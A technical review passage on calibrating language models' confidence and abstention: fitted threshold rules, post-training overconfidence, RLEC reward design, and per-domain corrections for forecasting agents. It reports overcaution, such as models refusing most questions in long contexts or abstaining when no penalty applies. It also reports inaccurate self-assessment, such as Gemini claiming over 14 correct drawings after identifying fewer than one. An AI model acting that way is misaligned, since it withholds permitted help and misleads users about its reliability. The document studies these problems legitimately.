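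The researchers estimated that 67% of the steering effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how confidence led to abstention. This split is less certain than the overall effect because their measure of the shift in confidence is close to the decision itself. They took the change in the best answer's probability and subtracted the change in the abstention option's probability, and the model abstains when the abstention option is the more probable of the two.

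### GPT-4o's fitted rule

In the fourth phase, the prompt included a confidence threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The model's instructions were to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, give that answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice.

The researchers fitted an equation to GPT-4o's 11,000 decisions, using the confidence from the first phase. Leaving out a small term for difficulty, the threshold at which GPT-4o abstained half the time was:

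Switch point = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

If a model followed the rule exactly, its switch point would equal its confidence. At 80% confidence, it would answer whenever the threshold was below 80% and abstain whenever it was above. GPT-4o's switch point was 1.80 × 80 − 97.6 = 46% at 80% confidence and only 10% at 60% confidence. Below about 54% confidence, the formula gives a negative switch point, so GPT-4o would usually abstain even when the prompt set the threshold at zero.

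The switch was also gradual. According to the fitted equation, the chance of abstaining at threshold T is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(T − switch point)/31))

The table shows the results of this calculation, with the behaviour of a fully obedient model in brackets.

| GPT-4o's confidence | Abstains at a 50% threshold | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% (0%) | 89% (100%) | 93% (100%) |
| 80% | 53% (0%) | 72% (0%) | 80% (100%) |
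| 95% | 32% (0%) | 51% (0%) | 63% (0%) |

GPT-4o followed a different rule from the one in the prompt, but the instruction clearly had an effect. The stated threshold influenced the model's decisions about as much as its own confidence did, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by about one percentage point for every ten points added to the threshold.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o behaved as if errors cost more than unnecessary abstentions. In contrast, the newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too often. The abstention option may explain part of the difference, since advice from an all-knowing model is more attractive than saying "I don't know". GPT-4o's confidence figures were also corrected because its raw probabilities were too high. A model that relied on the raw probabilities would have looked less cautious.

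The other three models followed different rules. The last column is calculated from the fitted equations.

| Model | Switch point | At 80% confidence | Chance of abstaining at 80% confidence, as the threshold rises from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 × confidence − 97.6 | 46% | 53% to 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B, reworded prompt | 0.66 × confidence + 1.0 | 54% | 45% to 90% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.49 × confidence − 52.3 | 67% | 36% to 69% |
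| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.05 × confidence − 8.5 | 76% | 34% to 59% |

DeepSeek's switch point looks nearly right, but its decisions changed the least as the threshold rose. Its figures would also change if they accounted for question difficulty, which mattered more for DeepSeek than for GPT-4o. At 80% confidence on a question of average difficulty, its switch point would be a threshold of about 96%, so it would answer too readily.

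Gemma's row comes from a different prompt because the one used for the other models barely worked on it. The researchers chose this paraphrase because Gemma always abstained with it at a threshold of 100%. Moon's small models were similarly sensitive to paraphrase.

It is less clear whether a stated threshold changes only the cut-off or also the model's confidence. The researchers favour the first view, because confidence measured in the first phase still predicted GPT-4o's decisions at every threshold. But the probabilities that GPT-4o gave under the threshold prompt predicted abstention almost without need for the threshold itself. The researchers argue that these later probabilities already include the decision, but the result would look the same if the threshold had changed the model's confidence.

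The study covers older models that answered quiz questions without reasoning first, so its fitted numbers are weak evidence about current agents. The more general result is that a model can use its confidence and respond to a stated threshold, but still apply a different rule from the one the developer wrote.

### Two measures of confidence that only partly agree

A rule such as "abstain if you are less than 75% sure" assumes the model has one level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in its first-phase answers by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The correlation between this stated confidence and the corrected answer probabilities was only 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Qwen, with the other two models in between.

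Stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the answer probabilities. Even so, each measure helped to predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the other. Stated confidence therefore influenced the decision, or at least reflected something that did, despite being less accurate.

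In Gemma, the researchers could partly predict both measures from the model's internal state just before it answered. Once they accounted for that state, neither measure helped predict the other. The researchers conclude that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal signal.

A mismatch between a model's answer probability and its stated confidence could explain some failures to follow confidence thresholds. If the answer probability is 65% and the stated confidence is 90%, answering under a 75% threshold breaks the rule by the first measure but follows it by the second. The study doesn't test whether models would follow thresholds better if the two measures agreed more closely. Using ten broad categories would also lower the correlation between the measures somewhat, even if the underlying signals were similar.

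### Post-training and the chat format

Post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, teaches models to follow instructions but also makes them more overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared raw and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The post-trained versions were run both with and without the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant messages.

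The models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows averages over the six models, and the last column is calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error of answer probabilities | Calibration error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 68% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained, no chat format | 72% | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 73% | 0.22 | 0.61 |

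The calibration errors for stated percentages are very high partly because the researchers asked the models to rate all four options in turn, and three quarters of those options were wrong. Post-training worsened the calibration of both stated percentages and answer probabilities in all six models, but the size of the effect varied widely. For answer probabilities, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.08 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.38 in Gemma 3 4B. The chat format had a smaller effect, and it improved the calibration of stated percentages for Llama 3.1 8B.

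This is good evidence that post-training as a whole causes overconfidence, because each comparison starts from the same raw model, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models, the programs that score replies during training, rated confident replies higher whether or not they were right. A prompt that asks for caution then has to work against habits the model learned from many scored examples. Using a raw model wouldn't solve the problem, because it hasn't learned to follow instructions.

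### Higher confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the post-trained models the same answers both as the model's own earlier reply and as part of the user's message. The confidence percentages the models stated averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as their own, and ratings on a scale from "very low" to "very high" were the equivalent of 27 points higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 11 and 22 points.

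The researchers put each of the four options in turn into the model's reply, including ones it would not have picked, so the bias seems to come largely from where the answer appears in the conversation. The wording of the question also differed slightly ("your answer" or "the answer"), which may have contributed.

The four options are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Instead, its average confidence levels added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Moving an answer into the user's message reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. It isn't clear that this also made the models better at spotting wrong answers, because lower confidence alone improves calibration when most of the answers are wrong.

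When Kaddour and colleagues had models review patches written by other models, the reviewers were overconfident in every combination. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of another model family, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Bias towards their own work therefore doesn't explain the overconfidence of coding agents.

Seeing a finished answer may raise an agent's confidence in it, regardless of who wrote it. In one software repair, an agent that had seen only the task and the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success because it expected a key technical detail to be hard to find. A reviewer that saw the finished patch estimated 82%, noting that the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, but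 the differences were not statistically significant, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

A related bias is that models become more confident in an initial choice after making it and tend to keep it even when they receive evidence against it (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, 2025). An instruction to reconsider after answering would have to overcome this bias.

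### Poor results don't always lower confidence

People who do badly on a task usually lower their estimate of how well they did. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four chatbots on trivia questions, predictions and a game of identifying drawings. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's summary from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards. In the drawing game, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

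The chatbots were free versions available over the two years before the paper's publication in July 2025, and not all of them did badly. Cash and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 to predict American football games over nine weeks. It got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, a closer match than the people's average. But its estimate hardly varied from week to week, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for its accuracy. It may have been repeating a reasonable figure for football predictions without distinguishing harder weeks from easier ones.

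Noticing poor performance is harder than learning from reported results. When models saw their earlier results in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, many of the larger ones cut their acceptance rates much more than their estimates of success. The bad results mainly led these models to require more confidence before accepting a contract, and did less to correct their confidence itself.

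More capable models tended to learn better in this experiment, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Claude Sonnet models, and some smaller models became worse at telling which tasks they could solve. The models might also have learned more from their failures if the researchers had not switched off hidden reasoning. Because some models do adjust, a failure to learn from poor results can't be a general explanation.

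### Advice doesn't identify the errors

Telling a model "you are overconfident" informs it that its confidence is too high on average, but the developer wants lower confidence on the tasks that will fail. To adjust its confidence that way, the model needs information that distinguishes those tasks from the others. The bug-hunting prompt gave GPT-5.2-Codex a way to look for such information, yet its confidence fell equally on good and bad patches.

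A model may sometimes lack information about whether its answer will be right. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from Gemma's internal state just before it answered. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the corrected answer probabilities. If Gemma's internal state barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, no prompt can make the model abstain on the questions it would get wrong. But a simple classifier can miss information, and an agent can gather more by running tests or searching.

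Comparing several models' answers doesn't necessarily reveal the errors either. Before any work on the patches began, the three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues agreed on whether the repair would succeed in 87% of cases, but were right in only 13% of those. When they looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed less often, in 44% of cases, and were more often right, in 38% of those.

### Other instructions and long contexts

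A real system prompt may contain dozens of instructions, and each one makes it harder to follow all the others. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules that software could check, such as a word limit, an exact closing sentence or a list of forbidden words. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
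|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Some decline in how often a model follows every rule is inevitable, because more rules mean more chances to break one. If Claude Sonnet 5 followed each rule independently and as reliably as it did with 10 rules, it would follow all 40 rules in about 77% of essays. It did so in only 24%, so it also followed individual rules less reliably as their number grew. But none of the rules concerned confidence, and a model that breaks one of 80 rules can still follow most of the others.

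Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message didn't reliably help. With 160 rules, it improved compliance for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 35B, reduced it for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

Obeying one instruction can also mean breaking others. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions. It obeyed the one to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and by doing so broke four of the others without any warning. An instruction to express doubt could fail the same way if the required format has no field for it.

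Conflicting instructions are a particular risk for agents, which read instructions from several sources. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 50 scenarios in which an operator's instruction conflicted with others, such as a line in a user's request or a file. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction 76% to 85% of the time when the instructions appeared on their own, but only 46% to 70% when realistic text surrounded them. In realistic text, the later instruction was followed more than half the time in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. An agent could therefore follow a later request to "just give me your best answer" instead of a developer's rule about abstaining.

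A long context can change how often a model refuses to answer, even if its instructions stay the same. In a second experiment, Eliav gave models between about 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of invented facts (a token is a short piece of text) and asked questions containing a false claim. With the shortest text, Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to answer, but at 128,000 tokens it refused 90% of the time. Over the full range, Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15% to 79%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from almost 0% to 25%. A developer who tests a rule about refusing only on short prompts could get quite different behaviour late in a long task.

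Repeating an instruction can partly restore compliance. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that models met all the requirements much less often as the number of requirements grew, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90–100%. In those cases, the models had been able to follow the requirements even when they failed to.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) proposes that models fail to follow some instructions because instructions compete for attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. In a 60-line prompt, a reasoning procedure would get less attention than instructions that are easier to act on, such as a 30-word limit. The same could happen to "be well calibrated", which is vaguer than most other instructions. This explanation fits the measurements, but the paper infers it from the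 models' behaviour and earlier research, and doesn't measure attention directly.

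## Can training make a model follow instructions about confidence?

Training can teach a model to decide when to abstain based on a number in the prompt, at least for small and medium-sized open models answering mathematics, science and factual questions. The clearest success with a single model is RLEC, a method that ByteDance researchers published in October 2026, though it still misses its targets by a wide margin on obscure facts. Other attempts mostly made models more cautious regardless of the threshold in the prompt. These experiments didn't test agents on long tasks.

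### One model for every threshold

The same model may serve a doctor, for whom a wrong answer could be dangerous, and a quiz player who would rather hear a guess. Ideally, the developer would write a 95% confidence threshold in the doctor's prompt and a 20% threshold in the quiz player's, and the model would decline the right questions for each. At a 75% threshold, for example, at least 75% of the answers it gives should be right, and it should decline questions of which it would have answered fewer than 75% correctly.

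Ordinary training makes it harder for a model to follow instructions about confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If only right answers earn points, training encourages guessing, as ordinary tests do.

The simplest remedy is to deduct points for errors during training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this in *Honesty over Accuracy* after finding that 11 large models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions, even when the prompt specified penalties of up to 100 points. They trained five versions of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems, each with a different penalty. The version trained with no penalty declined almost none of the problems and got 11.4% of them wrong, while the version trained with a 10-point penalty declined 34% and got 2.8% wrong.

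Training with a penalty can make a model decline to answer when it is unsure, rather than guess. On one logic puzzle, a smaller model trained without a penalty wrote that it was stuck and then guessed. The version trained with a one-point penalty wrote much the same thing but declined to answer. A large penalty can also make a model give up too early. The model trained without a penalty solved another puzzle every time, but the version trained with a 10-point penalty declined in 72% of attempts.

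With this approach, the developer needs a separate model for each level of risk. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore also trained a single model on all five penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6 points, the average of the five, did slightly better. A model that ignores the stated penalty still receives this average penalty, so training can produce one general level of caution without teaching the model to use the number.

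### Explicit Risk Thresholding

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Wu and colleagues who wrote *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, had already encountered the same problem with thresholds in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, draws a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each training problem and puts it in the prompt. The rewards follow Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

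The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME, a hard competition for school students. The model made fewer errors as training went on, but its rates of error and refusal hardly varied with the threshold. It declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1. The researchers called these experiments preliminary and attributed the results to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

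They then stopped telling the model the threshold. Instead, they trained it to state the probability p that its answer was right, and compared p with the threshold afterwards. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was:

Reward = y − (p − y)²

The model earns a point for a correct answer and loses the squared error that the Brier score measures. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.90, against 0.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was slightly higher (40% against 36%). So a model of this size can learn to judge its chances on mathematics problems fairly well, but this one had not learned to use a threshold in the prompt.

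### How the size of the penalty disappears

He and colleagues traced the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm. Explicit Risk Thresholding used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of replies to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

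Suppose a group contains six abstentions, which score 0, and two wrong answers. The table shows what happens to a wrong answer at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 75% | −3 | −2.25 | −1.73 |
| 90% | −9 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

The penalty is nine times as large at 90% as at 50%, but training discourages the wrong answer equally in both cases.

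The same thing happens in any group with only two reward values. Let d be the gap between them and r the share of replies with the higher one. The higher reward is then (1 − r)d above the average, the lower one is rd below it, and the standard deviation is d√(r(1 − r)). Dividing by the standard deviation cancels d:

Advantage of the better replies = √((1 − r)/r)

Advantage of the worse replies = −√(r/(1 − r))

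Neither formula contains the threshold. If every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Only groups that include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some information about the size of the penalty. These groups were rare in the reproduction of the method by He and colleagues, and became rarer as training went on. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 replies didn't solve the problem.

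### Rescaled rewards and a schedule

The main change in reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets (RLEC) is that it subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so larger penalties have larger effects.

This creates another problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. At 99% it is already 99 points. A few groups with high thresholds could dominate training and make it unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b, where b controls how strongly it shrinks them:

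| Reply | Reward | With b = 0 | With b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | (1 − t)^b | 1 | 1 − t |
| Wrong answer | −t(1 − t)^(b − 1) | −t/(1 − t) | −t |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rescaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is:

p(1 − t)^b − (1 − p)t(1 − t)^(b − 1) = (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (p − t)

For any threshold below 100%, the first factor is positive, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is above t.

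Setting b = 1 limits every penalty to at most one point, but it also makes the gap between a right and a wrong answer one point at every threshold. A group that contains only right and wrong answers then gives no information about the threshold, much as before. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model gets a strong signal early and more stable updates later.

He and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time in Qwen3-4B. When they restored the division by the standard deviation, or kept b at 1 throughout, the model abstained almost equally often at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b at 0.5, it took about 400 training steps to distinguish them clearly.

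The schedule matters less than removing the division. At the end of training, fixed values of 0 and 0.5 gave slightly better overall scores than the schedule. When the model had to answer, the schedule gave higher accuracy, mainly on AIME (20%, compared with 16% for either fixed value). The researchers trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### What RLEC achieved

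The training set had 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems, and half asked about supplied passages, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. The thresholds could be any whole percentage from 0% to 90%.

He and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B on eight sets of questions. With RLEC training, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% as the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding, with a fixed penalty or with no penalty hardly changed. The number in the prompt therefore influenced the RLEC-trained model's decisions, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90% that the prompt required.

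Results differ greatly among the eight sets, which the averages don't show. The table gives some results for a larger model, with 30 billion parameters. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0% to 90%. The score at threshold t is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

| Question set | Accuracy when it must answer | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, RLEC | Score, RLEC |
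|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95% | 0 points | 0 points | +0.50 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27% | 22 points | 0 points | +0.09 |
| HotpotQA (supplied passages) | 67% | 4 points | 1 point | +0.26 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47% | 11 points | 7 points | +0.11 |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 20% | 27 points | 21 points | −0.02 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8% | 37 points | 37 points | −0.13 |

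The model also found AIME hard, but it met the thresholds there. He and colleagues suggest that errors on obscure facts more often come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder for the model to tell which questions it can answer. The training set may also have contributed, since it contained no questions that the model had to answer from memory alone.

RLEC could also follow small changes in the threshold. The researchers tested it on AIME with every whole-number threshold up to 95%, although training had only used thresholds up to 90%. It abstained steadily more often as the threshold rose, and its accuracy on the questions it answered generally met or exceeded the threshold.

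It is less clear that this is better than training a model to state its confidence and letting software apply the threshold. He and colleagues compared RLEC with such a method, called RLCR. RLCR had the better overall score with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC did with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). RLCR's stated confidence always came in steps of ten percentage points, which limited how finely software could adjust the threshold.

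### Unseen thresholds and one line about brevity

Moon tested whether a model could learn the rule from examples of correct decisions, training OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions with a method called threshold-conditioned abstention tuning (TCAT). Moon first estimated the model's chance of being right on each question by having it judge its own answer, then correcting that judgement with known results. If the estimate was above the threshold, the training example gave the model's answer, and otherwise it gave "I don't know". The examples used only two thresholds, 50% and 90%, and some had prompts that gave no rule or forbade abstaining.

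The trained model answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and none at 90%. At 75%, it declined about 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an estimated chance above the threshold.

The model's caution also depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to over 93%. When the prompt expressed the rule as point penalties, implying thresholds from 50% to 80%, the model answered 32% to 42% of the questions and didn't answer fewer as the penalty rose.

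Training on four thresholds helped the model follow different thresholds but not cope with changes in the prompt's wording. The new version answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It almost never declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. It scored better than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, which were not in its training examples, but not at 75%. When the prompt included the line about brevity, it again answered 93% of the questions. Moon trained this version only once and on 50% more examples, so the improvement may not come only from the extra thresholds.

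RLEC's training covered about 90 thresholds, which may be why it handled new ones better. But He and colleagues used the same wording in training and testing, so their results don't show whether adding an instruction to be brief would undo the effect of this training.

TCAT worked better on Qwen2.5-7B than on OLMo. At the 75% threshold, which was not in its training examples, Qwen's score rose from −0.054 to +0.088 (always abstaining scores 0). Qwen also chose which questions to answer better than a version trained on another model's estimates, which suggests it had learned something about its own abilities. OLMo showed no such advantage and may have learned only which questions are generally hard. The training examples could explain the difference between the two models. At the 90% threshold, 29% of Qwen's examples gave an answer, compared with 3% of OLMo's, so OLMo had very few examples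 where answering was right. The Qwen result comes from a single training run and 500 test questions.

Moon also tried training OLMo to state better probabilities. In two of three runs, the model learned to give almost every answer a probability of 29%. This brought its average confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but software could hardly use the probabilities to tell right answers from wrong ones.

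### A smaller experiment with the same reward

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions with confidence thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. They trained each version of the method three times and tested at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Before training, the model answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. The version trained on every question at all three thresholds answered only 28% and got 22% of those answers wrong. Its score was barely higher than the score for always abstaining.

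To test whether the model had learned to follow the threshold, the researchers trained a control version with the same prompts but a constant penalty. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points in the main version and 2.2 points in the control, so tying the penalty to the threshold did not make the model more responsive to it. Tying the penalty raised the average score, but not in all three runs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

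This result fits He and colleagues' explanation. Terven and colleagues had already removed the division by the standard deviation, so removing it isn't enough by itself. Their reward was the same as RLEC's with b fixed at 1, and RLEC also failed to distinguish thresholds with that setting. As they point out, if every reply in a group is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the shift. Their experiment was also much smaller than RLEC's and limited replies to 32 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

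The researchers got better results when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers. Software showed an answer only if the judge's estimate was above the threshold. This method raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 15%, compared with a filter based on the original model's assessment of its own answers. On a different set of factual questions, however, the method still scored slightly lower than always abstaining would have.

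### General standards for honesty

Developers also train models towards written standards for good behaviour in general. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access Claude models. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, says the document discusses the "high standards of honesty" that the company wants Claude to meet. A set of outside notes, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, lists being calibrated among these standards. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses.

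Training a model on a general standard of calibration could affect its confidence more than putting the same words in a prompt, because training changes the model itself. But such a standard resembles advice, so it may give the model one usual level of caution, as a fixed penalty did for each of the models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained. To teach a model to act differently at thresholds of 75% and 90%, the training would also need to include examples with different thresholds and reward different decisions at each one.

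## How do developers replace general advice with corrections for one domain?

Suppose an agent handles equal numbers of tasks in two domains. In domain A it states 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time. In domain B it states 60% confidence and is right 80% of the time. A developer who looks only at the combined results sees that average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, and may conclude that nothing needs fixing. The table shows how three changes would affect the Brier score.

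| Change | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | Brier score in A | Brier score in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| The agent obeys "be 10 points less confident" | 70% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every task gets the overall average | 70% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| The developer corrects each domain separately | 60% | 80% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

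The instruction makes the average score worse even though the agent obeys it perfectly. It halves the gap between confidence and accuracy in domain A but widens the gap in domain B from 20 points to 30. Separate corrections close both gaps. They also raise the AUROC across the two domains from 0.38 to 0.62, because the agent had been more confident in the domain where it was less reliable. Every task within a domain still gets the same confidence level, so the corrections don't help identify which tasks within a domain will fail.

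Developers can correct a model's stated confidence in one domain by giving the model written notes about its past results, or by fitting a function that adjusts the number afterwards. Fitted functions have improved several forecasting systems, usually modestly. But a function that suits one model or set of questions can make stated confidence less accurate for another. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, where forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

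### Errors that run in opposite directions

The closest real case to the two-domain example comes from product recommendations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested four models on three catalogues and checked whether the items they recommended were in the catalogue. Average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in all 12 combinations of model and catalogue, while the share of real items ranged from 39% to 99%. On MovieLens, a film catalogue, at least 97% of each model's recommendations were real, but average stated confidence was only 78% to 86%, so all four models were underconfident. The models were underconfident in seven of the 12 combinations and overconfident in five. Each model had a usual level of confidence, and the catalogue mostly determined whether that level was too high or too low.

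Forecasting agents also make errors in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave agents 1,417 questions about events in late 2025 and a stored collection of web pages from before the outcomes. Experienced human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and found significant reasoning errors in 24 (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). The table gives four cases from that paper and from FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*.

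| Question | Agent's forecast | Outcome | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will more than 1.3 million people vote for mayor of New York? | 25% | Over 2 million voted | The agent calculated 1.34 million, then distrusted its own method |
| Will the UN Security Council adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto? | 8% | It did, on 17 November | The agent described the route that the resolution later took, then discounted it |
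| Will the Argentine peso lose at least 8% by the end of the year? | 85% | It lost about 5% | The agent gave seven paragraphs to the fall and one bullet point to the election result that prevented it |
| Will Nigerian university staff declare a strike of at least a week? | 72% | No such strike | The agent treated a union leader's threat as a commitment |

One outcome can't show that a forecast was badly calibrated, since events with an 8% chance sometimes happen. The agent's reasoning is stronger evidence. In the New York case, the agent worked out the right answer and then moved away from it. In the Nigerian case, a more accurate forecasting system gave a 30% chance, while the Opus agent repeated its mistake on a second run, giving 75%. But the reviewers chose the agent's worst forecasts, so these cases don't show how common each kind of error is.

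Across all its forecasts, the Opus agent was well calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.131, and poor calibration accounted for about 0.005 of that. Applying a single correction function to every forecast could therefore lower the score by at most about 0.005. A larger improvement would require distinguishing the cases where the agent is too cautious from those where it is too bold.

Developers can group questions by subject, but weak subjects vary by model, so a list made for one model can't be used to correct another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on geopolitics and politics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger calibration errors on entertainment and technology. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), however, entertainment was one of Claude Opus 4.5's best subjects, with 79% of its forecasts on the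 right side.

Some domains may need no correction. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in models' probabilities for football matches, so advice to be more or less confident would have had no average error to correct. The models' separate confidence ratings were useful for ranking forecasts, since the favoured outcome occurred in 73% of matches in the highest confidence group and 50% in the lowest.

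### From a log to a correction

The first step is to log each prediction before the result arrives, with the stated probability, the date, the model version and the prompt. If the agent may decline tasks, the log should also include its best guess on the tasks it declines. Otherwise the developer learns only about tasks the agent was confident enough to attempt.

The developer then sorts the predictions into domains, using only information that was available beforehand. Sorting them by how hard they turned out to be would make any agent look overconfident on the "hard" ones.

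Next, the developer compares the agent's average confidence with its share of right answers in each domain. If the agent got 60 of 100 tasks right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be chance. If it got 15 of 25 right, the margin is about 19 points, and the same gap barely exceeds it. Averages also hide errors that cancel out within a domain, so with enough data the developer should check high-confidence and low-confidence answers separately.

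A low success rate doesn't by itself mean that the agent is overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the correct outcome on only 36% of 11 cryptocurrency questions, yet its Brier score was 0.240, slightly better than answering 50% every time. On 19 questions in the "Mentions" category, it was right 53% of the time but had a worse Brier score of 0.357, so it must have been much more confident when it was wrong.

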